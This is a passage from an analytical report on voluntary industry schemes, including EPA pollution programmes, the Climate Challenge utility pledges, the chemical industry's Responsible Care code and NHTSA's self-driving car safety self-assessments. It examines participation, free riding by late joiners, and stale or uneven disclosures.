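None of this explains why the two plant-level studies differ, but imprecise estimates may be one reason. In the versions of the model that Vidovic and Khanna tabulate, the estimated effect is generally a reduction, but the margins of error are very wide. In one version, the best estimate is a cut of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval running from a cut of more than 60% to more than a doubling. That range does not rule out an effect as large as the one Bi and Khanna found. Joining probably did lead to some reduction, but its size remains unsettled.

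### What lasted after 1995

When the programme ended, participants lost the EPA's recognition and had no further pledge to meet. In *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017) examined what some 12,000 manufacturing plants did next, up to 2013. They distinguished between preventing pollution and dealing with it afterwards. A plant can reduce pollution at source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent with a safer one. It can also recycle chemicals from its waste, burn them for energy (which the EPA calls recovery), or treat the waste to destroy or stabilise them. The EPA ranks source reduction first of these methods and treatment last.

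McGuire and colleagues estimated how much a company's participation in 33/50 changed the probability that its plants would report using each practice. The figures below are for the 17 targeted chemicals, in percentage points.

| Practice | 1991–1995 | 1996–2004 | 2005–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reduction | +9 | −5 | −4 (not significant) |
| Recycling | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Recovery for energy | +10 | +4 (not significant) | 0 |
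| Treatment | +35 | +31 | +24 |

Participants' lead in source reduction, the practice the EPA most wanted to encourage, disappeared as soon as the programme ended, but their lead in treatment was still large 18 years later. The pattern was much the same for chemicals outside the programme. A likely reason is that treatment equipment keeps running once a company has paid for it, whereas every new source-reduction measure needs a new decision, and after 1995 nobody was asking for one.

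The fall in source reduction is less alarming than it looks because the inventory counts only new measures. A factory that switched to a safer solvent in 1993 may still have been using it in 2013 without reporting it again. The data on these practices start when the programme did, so McGuire and colleagues could not check whether participants had already been using treatment more than other plants.

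Evidence on releases after 1995 is mixed. *Is there Life after Death?*, a 2016 conference draft by the same three researchers, Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, estimated that participants cut their releases by up to 66% during the programme and by a further 20% to 30% between 1996 and 2013. According to McGuire and colleagues, however, Bi and Khanna found no effect on releases in the years immediately after the programme ended. Hoang and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper by Innes, Sam and others, which found that participants filed fewer patents after 1995. That result is more consistent with the decline in source reduction than with a lasting change in how companies worked.

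### Who joined Performance Track

Performance Track required more of its members than 33/50 did. Besides obeying the law and setting its own goals, a site had to complete a 29-page application, run a formal system for managing its environmental impact, and report every year. After three years it had to apply again. The EPA admitted 783 of the 1,044 applicants (75%) over the programme's life, and 547 were members when it closed. The other 236 sites, about 30% of those admitted, had left, even though membership had peaked only the year before. The EPA ended the membership of some sites for failing to report on time, and asked others to withdraw after inspecting their management systems.

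Five large organisations, including 3M, Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, owned 142 of the 547 sites, so a decision by one head office could change the membership count by dozens.

The EPA described the sites in Performance Track as the country's top environmental performers. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) found no evidence for this. The application process never compared a site with others in its industry, so the EPA had no basis for ranking it. The agency also visited fewer than a third of the sites it admitted. Of the 24 it visited in 2003, 15 had substandard management systems, and the agency then began to require independent audits.

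Comparisons with other sites gave mixed results. Admitted sites released less toxic material than applicants that did not get in. In a rough check by the EPA's Inspector General, 22 of 27 members had lower toxic releases than their industry's average, but 37% of the members examined had a worse compliance record than average. Only 2 of 30 had met all their commitments. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that sites had met more than half of them. Coglianese and Nash found that about 65% of 129 members fell in the riskier half of all reporting sites in an EPA ranking of health risks from toxic releases, although the ranking does not adjust for site size, so large factories tend to score worse.

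Coglianese, Nash and their collaborators matched five members with five similar sites that had never applied, and interviewed the environmental managers at all ten to find out what distinguished the members. The sites in each pair had similar legal records and faced similar pressure from customers and neighbours. The members' managers had more support from their superiors for joining and were keener to build relationships with regulators and local groups. The other managers saw little point in publicising their environmental work, and one said, "You just can't do everything."

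A larger survey of applicants and other sites in four industries, with 678 replies, pointed the same way.

| Average rating in the survey | Applicants | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management's support for voluntary programmes | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Importance of recognition from government | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| How often the site sought the views of community or environmental groups | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Value of exemption from inspections | 3.2 | 3.2 |
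| Likelihood of strict regulation in future | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Coglianese and Nash call the members "extroverts". Nearly 58% of applicants were active in at least one of six other voluntary programmes, compared with 15.5% of the other sites. Sponsors that attract such companies may be recruiting those most inclined to join voluntary programmes, whatever their environmental record.

The table gives little evidence that companies joined out of fear of regulation, which seems to contradict Innes and Sam's findings on 33/50. One plausible reason for the difference is that about half of Performance Track's members held no major environmental permit, so lighter inspection was worth little to them. The EPA estimated in 2004 that the programme's regulatory concessions would save the average member only about $1,350 a year. Another is that Innes and Sam studied what companies did, while the survey recorded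 what managers said about their motives, and managers may be readier to mention recognition than a wish to avoid inspectors.

### Why the EPA closed Performance Track

The programme ended because its sponsor withdrew. Environmental groups had argued since 2005 that it rewarded polluters with weaker oversight, and members of Congress had questioned its cost. In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a front-page investigation in which Lisa Jackson, soon to be Barack Obama's nominee to lead the EPA, called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". Jackson announced its closure in March 2009, about two months after taking office, saying that Performance Track belonged to "a different era". It officially ended on 14 May.

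Money and staff probably mattered too. Some EPA officials doubted that special concessions for so few sites were worth the work of creating them. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, assessed the programme with EPA funding and published its report in 2010, after the programme closed. According to Coglianese and Nash, RAND concluded that the EPA had not defined its membership criteria well enough, so it could be accused of including members that did not deserve their place.

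All 547 remaining members lost their status at once, so the closure does not show whether they would have stayed. Some former members clearly valued membership, because they helped set up a private successor, the Stewardship Action Council, which later had more than a hundred members. In 2010 the EPA also decided to end Climate Leaders, a programme for companies that set targets for their greenhouse gas emissions. One reason it gave was that new rules required companies to report those emissions, so this was a case of a law replacing a voluntary scheme.

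### Enrolment across the EPA's programmes

The EPA's voluntary programmes as a group grew for most of the 1990s. Mazurek's participation totals include local governments and non-profit organisations as well as companies.

| Year | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 400 | 1,944 | 3,275 | 4,489 | 6,695 | 6,882 |

Mazurek's yearly figures stop there, but the EPA estimated that the total had passed 7,000 by 1998 and was about 11,000 in 2002. These figures are strong evidence against any general rule that voluntary schemes lose members. They are weaker evidence about what happens within a scheme. None of the EPA programmes on Mazurek's list has a start date before 1991, and the agency launched new ones almost every year, so the total could have risen even if some older programmes were shrinking. In 1996, the year after 33/50 ended, the net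 gain was only 187.

A single programme can also grow for decades. The US workplace safety regulator started the Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982, and the EPA modelled Performance Track on them. They had 542 member sites in 2000, and by October 2013 the federal scheme alone had 1,588. In 2009, government auditors found that some sites had remained members after they stopped meeting the programme's standards. At 12% of sites, at least one measure of injuries or illness was worse than the industry average.

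## Why later joiners tend to do less

A scheme's average can fall as its membership grows because newcomers do less than the founders. The usual explanation for this is free riding, which means benefiting from other companies' work without doing a fair share. Companies outside a scheme can free ride if it saves the whole industry from a law. Members can free ride by using the scheme's name without doing the work it requires.

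### How a good name attracts free riders

A scheme's founders are often the companies with the most to lose from the law they hope to prevent. They negotiate the terms and have to show lawmakers some results. If they succeed, every company in the industry escapes the law, so joining later doesn't help a company avoid it. A late joiner can still share in the reputation the founders have built.

Suppose a latecomer gains 6 from this reputation, loses 1 by signing up, and loses a further 10 by doing what the scheme asks. Its net payoff is 0 if it stays out, -5 if it joins and does the work, and 5 if it joins without doing the work, so it joins and does nothing more.

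Now suppose someone checks whether members do the work, and exposure would cost a company 20. Joining on paper is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 25%. The latecomer's best choice is then to stay out, because doing the work still costs more than the reputation is worth. In this example, checking protects the scheme's reputation by keeping free riders out, but it does not make them real participants.

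As in the club account, a scheme's name should lose value without checks, because outsiders will notice that members are no better than other companies. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) separates free riding from two related problems: adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which companies slacken after joining because nobody is watching.

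### Climate Challenge

The best-known comparison of early and late joiners concerns American electric utilities. In 1993 President Clinton pledged to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable emission permits. The utilities' trade associations responded by negotiating a voluntary programme, Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. The department said openly that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary.

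Each utility that joined set its own target for 2000, promised to report every year, and could leave at any time without penalty. The department reviewed the reports but did not punish companies that missed their targets. By 2000 it had signed 124 agreements, covering companies that produced about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions in 1990. Only 18 of these came after the March 1995 signing ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore.

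Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities, which produced 61% of US electricity between 1995 and 2000. They counted the 62 that signed at the ceremony as early joiners because these utilities had helped negotiate the terms. Another 21 signed between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined.

The study used a two-stage method to allow for selection. It estimated from each utility's traits how likely it was to join early, join late or stay out, then tested whether those probabilities predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000. It called a group's participation substantive if the group's emissions fell significantly more than those of non-participants, and symbolic otherwise. The labels therefore describe groups and do not show which utilities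 kept their promises.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners had significantly lower emissions than non-participants, but late joiners did not. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. They estimated the relative fall in emissions at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants.

Those percentages are hard to accept as stated, though the direction of the result is more credible. In the worked example, joining early cuts a utility's emission rate from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a fall of about 70%. The 14.1% figure is a fifth of that, so it appears to be a yearly average over five years, and the 1.6% figure fits the same arithmetic. A typical utility would have had to replace most of its coal-fired generation to cut its emission rate by 70% so quickly.

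### What set the two groups apart

The two groups also faced different pressures before they joined. The table shows the statistically significant differences, with the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Early joiners compared with late joiners | Late joiners compared with non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Support for environmental laws among their states' members of Congress | Stronger | No clear difference |
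| Spending on regulatory cases | Higher | No clear difference |
| Membership of the main trade association | More common | No clear difference |
| Being among the four largest sellers in a state | More common | No clear difference |
| Investment in air pollution controls | Higher | Lower |
| Number of subsidiaries | Higher | Higher |
| Productive efficiency | No clear difference | Higher |
| Share of electricity from fossil fuels | Higher | Lower |

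Among participants, trade association members had roughly twice the odds of having joined early, and companies among a state's largest sellers had more than three times the odds. Late joiners resembled the companies that never joined in how much political pressure they faced and how visible they were.

Companies under so little pressure may have joined because staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit group, put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not taken part. Joining had also become safer for a company that planned to do little. In October 1996 the department announced that participants' pledges amounted to 45% of the cuts the United States had promised in 1992. A company that joined after that could reasonably assume the programme would look successful without its help.

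The founders had reasons to tolerate such members. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that a large membership helped to keep the agreement alive, and that a walkout by its most visible members might have destroyed it. They also note that outsiders paid little attention to what participants did. Climate Challenge supports the early steps of the free-riding account better than the last one, because the study offers no sign that the programme's name lost its value before the programme ended.

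### What the Climate Challenge study cannot rule out

The estimate for the small group of late joiners is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 tons per megawatt-hour below non-participants to 0.63 tons above, so it does not exclude a substantial cut. Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared each group's emissions with those of non-participants, but did not directly test whether early and late joiners differed from each other.

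Late joiners also had less time to act before the study ended. Ten of the 18 late agreements date from 1997 or 1998, which left companies two or three years to change how they generated power. A utility that planned to replace a coal plant over six years would look like a free rider in these data.

Early joiners may also have been cleaner from the start. The study's outcome is a utility's annual emission rate, not the change in that rate since before the programme. The model adjusts for fuel mix and plant age, but any remaining head start could look like a result of joining. Early joiners had invested more in pollution controls before joining, and the department had hinted that companies might later receive credit for cuts they had recorded. Some may have joined to register reductions already under way.

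The study also did not check whether utilities kept their own pledges, and a company that pledged little could have done so with little effect on its emissions. In the title of an earlier draft, Delmas and Montes-Sancho asked whether late joiners were "the free riders", and in the draft they treated symbolic participation as free riding. The published version mostly uses the more cautious word "symbolic", which fits the evidence better because emissions alone do not show why a company did so little.

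### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code gives less support to the idea that latecomers are the problem. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created the code in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety and relations with neighbours.

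The code required companies to reduce waste continuously but did not say by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the first major study the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

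*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox used the federal inventory of toxic releases, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Between 1990 and 1996, the number of participating companies in their data rose from 130 to 160.

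Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant in the simpler analysis, but only about a ninth of the usual variation in companies' yearly results. The gap was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They were cautious about claiming that the code had done harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

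Non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 than before the code began, while members' was only about 2 points higher. One possible explanation is that the code drew public attention to the companies outside it. Another is that members reported their releases more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox found little evidence for the pattern that the free-riding account predicts, in which companies entering after 1990 would differ from the founding members and dirty companies would rush to join while clean ones left. Like the founders, the newcomers tended to be large companies that polluted more than others in their sector. Their releases did not change significantly after they joined. The one visible difference was that well-known companies were more likely than others to be founders, but not significantly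 more likely to join later.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the founding members did not volunteer for the code individually. They already belonged to the association, and some may have accepted the code to remain members. Even so, participation seems to have been weak from the beginning, and the data do not show a shift from committed founders to inactive later joiners.

The code covered accidents as well as pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched participating plants with similar outsiders, estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that the code was more than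 a show. Companies may have worked harder on accidents than on routine emissions because an accident at one plant can harm the reputation of every chemical company.

Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of that shared reputation, found that the harm one company's accident did to others in the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If the code caused that decrease, members benefited whether or not their own plants were improving, which made free riding worthwhile.

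### What changed after outside certification

By 2002 the association had decided that self-assessment was no longer enough. Laws covered 75% of the activities in the code, up from 13% in 1988, so membership did less to set a company apart. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, performance had levelled off in some areas and outsiders gave the programme little recognition or support. Free riding was at most one reason the programme's name had lost value, since by then the law covered most of what even fully compliant members did under the code.

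The association replaced the old codes with a management system that outside auditors had to certify. It launched certification in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits, which they must repeat every three years. Quality Digest reports that members argued fiercely over the change, partly because no other national chemical association had adopted anything like it.

This kind of audit examines how a company manages its plants rather than how much they pollute. The American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance* explains that auditors review records, observe workplaces and interview employees to see whether a company follows the required system and its own policies. A company with a sound system and high emissions could pass. Companies that fail to meet their audit obligations go through the Council's governance process.

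Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared participating plants with other chemical plants before and after the rule took effect, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied a similar method to 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

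An earlier version of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), leaves slightly more room for doubt. The average effect was mostly insignificant, but certified plants showed signs of a reduction in 2009 and 2010. A delay is plausible, since companies had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audit. But the recession that ended in mid-2009 and the recovery that followed may also have affected emissions by changing how much the plants produced.

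The 2013 version also left out every plant that moved between participating and non-participating companies during the period. This made the comparison clearer but prevented the analysis from detecting the effect described in the worked example. If audits drove out companies that had joined in name only, or discouraged new ones from applying, the membership would have improved without any remaining plant becoming cleaner.

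There is some evidence of departures, but not of their cause. In September 2005 the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, a separate body with about 280 member companies, dropped Responsible Care, which it had used under licence, and started its own programme. Its president, quoted in Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move* (2005), described the decision as a search for better ways to get results. The timing is consistent with a wish to avoid audits but does not prove that this was the motive.

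The Responsible Care programme still attracts companies while requiring certification and regular audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under outside audit, and in June 2026 the council announced five new members and two new Responsible Care partners (American Chemistry Council, 2026). These figures do not include the number of companies that left.

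### Are late joiners just smaller, poorer or less exposed?

Late joiners may do less for reasons unrelated to free riding. A small company has fewer specialists, a poor one cannot afford new equipment, and one that nobody watches has less to gain from a visible effort.

In Climate Challenge, size explains part of the difference. Late joiners had fewer subsidiaries than early joiners, but more than the companies that stayed out. Lack of resources is a weaker explanation, because late joiners were about as efficient as early ones and more efficient than non-participants. But efficiency is only a rough guide to what a company can afford, and the study did not measure profits. Visibility and political pressure are the best explanation, since early joiners had more of both.

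Exposure and free riding are compatible explanations. Weak pressure explains why a utility would not cut its emissions, but not why it would publicly promise to do so. Free riding explains the promise, because a utility can improve its reputation with little effort by signing.

Evidence from other schemes suggests that the gap between early and late joiners can persist even with outside checks. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires audits by independent certifiers. Vidovic and colleagues (2013) report that studies by Toffel and by Russo found that early adopters performed better than later ones. If auditors were already excluding companies that had joined only on paper, some of that gap probably reflects differences between the companies that join early and those that join late. Russo also found that emissions fell the longer a site had been certified,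 so time in a scheme matters as well.

Better evidence would compare what each company did with what it promised. A small utility that achieved the modest cut it pledged was not free riding, but one that ignored a large pledge may have been. Climate Challenge required individual targets and annual reports, so its records could in principle allow this comparison. Researchers should also measure companies the same number of years after joining, to avoid mistaking a late start for a lack of effort. The same caution applies to the score gap between the first and second groups of AI companies that signed the White House's safety commitments.

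Another test would be to compare late joiners with outsiders of similar size, wealth and exposure. Late joiners that are doing what they can with limited means should still do somewhat more than these outsiders. If they do no more while advertising their membership, free riding becomes the likelier explanation.

The clearest test of free riding comes when a scheme introduces checks, because free riders should then either leave or start doing the work. Small companies might also leave if audits cost too much, so researchers would need to know who paid for the audits and how the companies that left had performed beforehand. A sponsor could tell the two groups apart by paying small members' audit fees, which would give companies that left because of the cost a reason to return, but not those that joined only for the scheme's name.

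## Self-driving car safety reports published once and left unchanged

Researchers could judge the environmental schemes against pollution figures that companies had to file by law, but there is no comparable record of how carefully companies develop self-driving cars. The main evidence on NHTSA's Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) is therefore the safety reports, the agency's list of them, and its filings to the White House budget office. The number of participating companies has grown since the scheme began, but many of the reports are old, and some describe projects that no longer exist.

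### What NHTSA asked companies to publish

The VSSA is for companies that test or deploy an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that can together do the entire driving task on a sustained basis, according to *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The definition covers levels 3 to 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A level 3 system drives the vehicle but may ask a person to take over. A level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, but works only in certain places or conditions. A level 5 system has no such limits.

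NHTSA launched the scheme in September 2017 with guidance called *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, which invited each company to explain publicly how it handles 12 safety topics. The table shows how many hours NHTSA expects a company to spend on each topic.

| Topic | What the company explains | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | How it finds hazards and designs against malfunctions | 30 |
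| Operational design domain | Which roads, places, speeds and weather the system can handle | 25 |
| Object and event detection and response | How the system notices and reacts to road users and unusual situations | 45 |
| Fallback | How the vehicle reaches a safe state when something fails | 90 |
| Validation methods | How it tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads | 90 |
| Human-machine interface | How the vehicle communicates with people inside and outside it | 25 |
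| Vehicle cybersecurity | How it protects the vehicle from attack | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | How the vehicle protects people in a crash | 25 |
| Post-crash behaviour | How the vehicle makes itself safe after a crash | 25 |
| Data recording | What it records so that investigators can reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | How it teaches staff and users what the system can and cannot do | 45 |
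| Federal, state and local laws | How the system follows traffic law and adapts when the law changes | 85 |

NHTSA puts the cost of the total 600 hours at about $70,600 per report. That is little money for a carmaker, so if cost has kept large companies away, it was probably not the cost of writing the report.

Companies may use any format. Some have posted a general safety page on their website, and others a longer, printable document. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* covers one topic, crashworthiness, for an imaginary four-seat vehicle. In most items, NHTSA asks for a "summary", for example of crash simulations and testing benchmarks, but it never explicitly asks for test results.

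NHTSA does not review or approve the reports. Its staff read each new one, which the agency expects to take less than an hour, and spend about two minutes adding a link to an online index. The agency estimates the cost to the government at $256.24 a year.

Companies may have a more practical reason to publish, because some states use the reports. In the supporting statement for its 2025 filing, NHTSA wrote that states with permit systems review a company's VSSA before issuing a permit. In the public notice of the same filing, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), NHTSA wrote only that some states "may consider" the information.

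### Three reports in the first year

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, published the first report in October 2017. In early 2018 this was still the only report, according to *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments Shows NHTSA’s Voluntary Standards*, a press release from the Californian advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. At the time, 49 companies held permits to test self-driving vehicles in California.

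By September 2018 Ford and General Motors (GM) had joined, and the number of permit holders had risen to 55. Coverage was therefore about 5% on this rough measure, which leaves out companies that tested only in other states. Laing (2018), in *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports*, asked five other carmakers about their plans. Most gave a position rather than a reason:

- Volkswagen said that it was concentrating its testing in Germany and would submit a report "when the time is appropriate", alongside testing and deployment in the United States.
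- Honda had no plan to submit one in the near future.
- Hyundai would not release anything at that point.
- Toyota would continue to explore the idea.
- Fiat Chrysler would communicate with NHTSA "accordingly".

Volkswagen's explanation was the most specific, but its American subsidiary already held a California test permit. Volkswagen has since published a report. The 2026 index doesn't list any of the other four under its own name, although it does list Motional, which Hyundai partly owns.

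The carmakers gave these answers while Congress was considering a mandate. The House had passed a bill directing the transport department to require safety assessments within two years, and a Senate bill would have required a safety evaluation within 90 days of becoming law. If the threat of regulation were a strong motive here, more companies should have published by then. But a company that expected to have to file anyway, and doubted that its own report would stop the bill, had little to gain from publishing early.

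Participation then rose quickly. In October 2018 the chip maker Nvidia became the fifth company to publish, according to FenderBender's *Nvidia Releases Safety Report to NHTSA* (2018). NHTSA encouraged others and praised 12 companies in *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*. One of them, Uber, published only after one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. By June 2019 there were 16 reports, according to Dee Williams of NHTSA in the slide presentation *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (2019). Official encouragement, attention after the Tempe crash and the bills in Congress could each have contributed, but the timing does not show how much each did.

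### What became of the 16 reports

Comparing Williams's list with the 2026 index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page gives a simple survival count.

| Status in 2026 | Reports on the June 2019 list |
|---|---|
| Still listed (10) | Apple, Aurora, Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz (level 3), Navya, Nuro, Nvidia, Waymo, Zoox |
| Removed by NHTSA (5) | AutoX, Robomart, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple, Uber |
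| No longer mentioned (1) | Mercedes-Benz and Bosch (levels 4 and 5) |

About 63% of the reports are still listed after seven years, but that figure overstates how many are still useful. NHTSA removes a link when it stops working, whether or not the project has ended. Apple cancelled its car project in 2024, and GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis that December. Ford's report described a service that relied on technology from Argo AI, which closed in 2022. All three reports remain on the index because the companies still exist and their web pages still work. At most seven of the 16 reports therefore describe a continuing project.

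A start-up that fails usually loses its website and drops off the index, while a large company that abandons the same kind of work can stay listed indefinitely. Departures from the index are therefore mostly evidence of which companies went out of business or took down a page, and little evidence of which ones lost interest in disclosure.

The index has 26 live entries and nine removed ones. Adding the missing Mercedes-Benz and Bosch report makes 36, so about 20 reports have joined since June 2019. Four of those are gone: Argo AI, Local Motors, Locomation and Lyft. The total has continued to rise, but more slowly, with roughly ten new reports a year between October 2017 and June 2019 and about three a year since.

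### What NHTSA told the budget office

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before it collects information from the public, even when responding is voluntary. To renew an approval, the agency must estimate how many organisations will respond and how long it will take them, explain any change since the last estimate, and invite public comment. Sponsors of voluntary schemes seldom publish such figures otherwise. But the estimates are meant to measure paperwork, so the agency has no particular reason to check the quality of the disclosures or to date them carefully.

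NHTSA began renewing its approval for the VSSA in October 2024. To work out how many companies might publish a report, its staff combined the VSSA index, California's list of permit holders, and the companies that had reported crashes under a mandatory federal order. They then removed companies no longer operating in the United States. Of the 59 that remained, NHTSA counted 27 as having published a report.

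Coverage was therefore about 46%, far above the 5% of September 2018, although the two figures use different denominators. The 27 companies counted included four whose links no longer worked and two that had only a web page. Without the four dead links, coverage was 39%.

NHTSA also reported that it knew of no company that had updated its full report, though two had added an appendix. It assumed that none of the 27 would update in the next three years. The previous approval had anticipated 20 reports a year, and NHTSA cut the estimate to four, the average for 2022 to 2024. The industry's expected work fell from 12,000 to 2,400 hours a year.

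NHTSA could have made a higher forecast, since 32 companies had not published. It did not expect all of them to do so, because some were immature or worked through partners, and because the first 27 reports had taken seven years. OMB's current approval runs to 30 April 2028.

### Errors in the filing

Neither the dates in the filing nor its statement about updates holds up well. NHTSA's table of publication years reads as follows.

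| Year or status | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Web page only | Inactive link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The table has no report from 2017, when Waymo published its first, and only two from 2018 and 2019 combined. Yet Williams, at the same agency, had listed 16 by June 2019. NHTSA may have left out some companies that had since closed, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because ten of the 16 were still on the index in 2026, with working links. Two of the ten could be the reports dated 2018 and 2019, and two more could be the undated web pages. If NHTSA counted all ten, the table must list at least six under a later year than the one in which the company first published.

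The most likely explanation is that staff recorded the date of whatever version was online in 2024. If so, the table is evidence that several companies had replaced their reports, the opposite of what NHTSA concluded from it.

The documents show that at least two companies revised their reports. Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) drew on 3.5 million miles of driving on public roads. Waymo (2020) reissued the whole report that September, again covering all 12 topics, when its vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles. Much of the wording is the same, but Waymo added sections on deploying vehicles without a driver and on managing fatigue among its test drivers. It also removed the introduction's statement that 94% of crashes involve human error.

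Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has updated its safety report more often. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) was the third edition, and its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) is the fourth. If Aurora had left the 2022 edition in place, it would have been out of date by 2025. In December 2022, Aurora's vehicles operated in Pennsylvania, California and Texas, always with a human operator on board. In 2025, Aurora expected to operate in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and was close to launching driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston.

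Two other companies fall between updating a report and leaving it unchanged. Zoox's 2018 report dealt mostly with a test fleet of converted Toyota Highlanders, and Zoox (2021) added a second volume about the robotaxi it had designed from scratch. The new volume supplements the old one, so it may be one of the two "appendices" in NHTSA's count. NVIDIA's online report describes a safety system that the company announced in March 2025, so it has changed considerably since 2018.

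At least four of the ten surviving reports from 2019 have had a new edition, revision or supplement. Waymo and Aurora reissued theirs as they prepared or expanded driverless services, when they had progress to advertise. This fits the earlier calculation that a company gains from a new report only when it has improved enough to cover the cost. A company that has abandoned its project has no such reason to update its report, and NHTSA does not ask it to withdraw or correct the old one.

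By a rough estimate from the filing, 12 of the 59 companies (about 20%) had a current report, meaning one that NHTSA dated to 2022 or later. Including the two companies that had only a web page, which they may revise from time to time, raises the share to 24%. Either figure is about half the coverage implied by NHTSA's own count. Both depend on the table's unreliable dates, but those dates are the right ones to use if staff recorded the latest version of each report.

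### What the reports contain and leave out

John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog told Laing that the first three reports were "much more like slick marketing brochures" than evidence of which tests the vehicles had passed. He blamed the lack of a standard for what a report should contain. Simpson was campaigning for a mandate, but NHTSA's account partly supports his complaint. Williams noted that some companies discussed every topic at length while others took "a more basic approach".

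The four excerpts on fallback in Williams's slides vary widely in detail. One company explained that after a collision or a critical fault, its vehicle would turn on the hazard lights, sound the horn, hold the steering in its last position and slow at a constant rate until it stopped. Another wrote that its vehicle would slow down or pull over and stop safely "as appropriate", which gives an engineer almost nothing to question. None of the excerpts includes a figure, such as how often a company's vehicles had needed to make an emergency stop.

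Nvidia's 2018 report omitted the number of miles its cars had driven and the cities where it tested, according to FenderBender. Aurora's later editions are more specific about operating conditions. They give speed limits of 25 to 75 miles per hour, and the 2022 edition lists the weather in which the company may halt its tests, including heavy fog, high wind and ice.

In its comments on the 2024 renewal, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, noted that the VSSA does not ask companies how they will supply data that would let outsiders check their safety claims. IIHS wanted companies to state in each report where they would publish their crashes and the distance their vehicles had driven. Both are necessary because ten crashes in a million miles indicate a much higher risk than ten in a hundred million.

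NHTSA replied that the 2017 guidance determined what the reports contained, and that the renewal did not cover revising it. According to IIHS, NHTSA's mandatory order was still the only national crash-reporting requirement for self-driving cars in April 2026.

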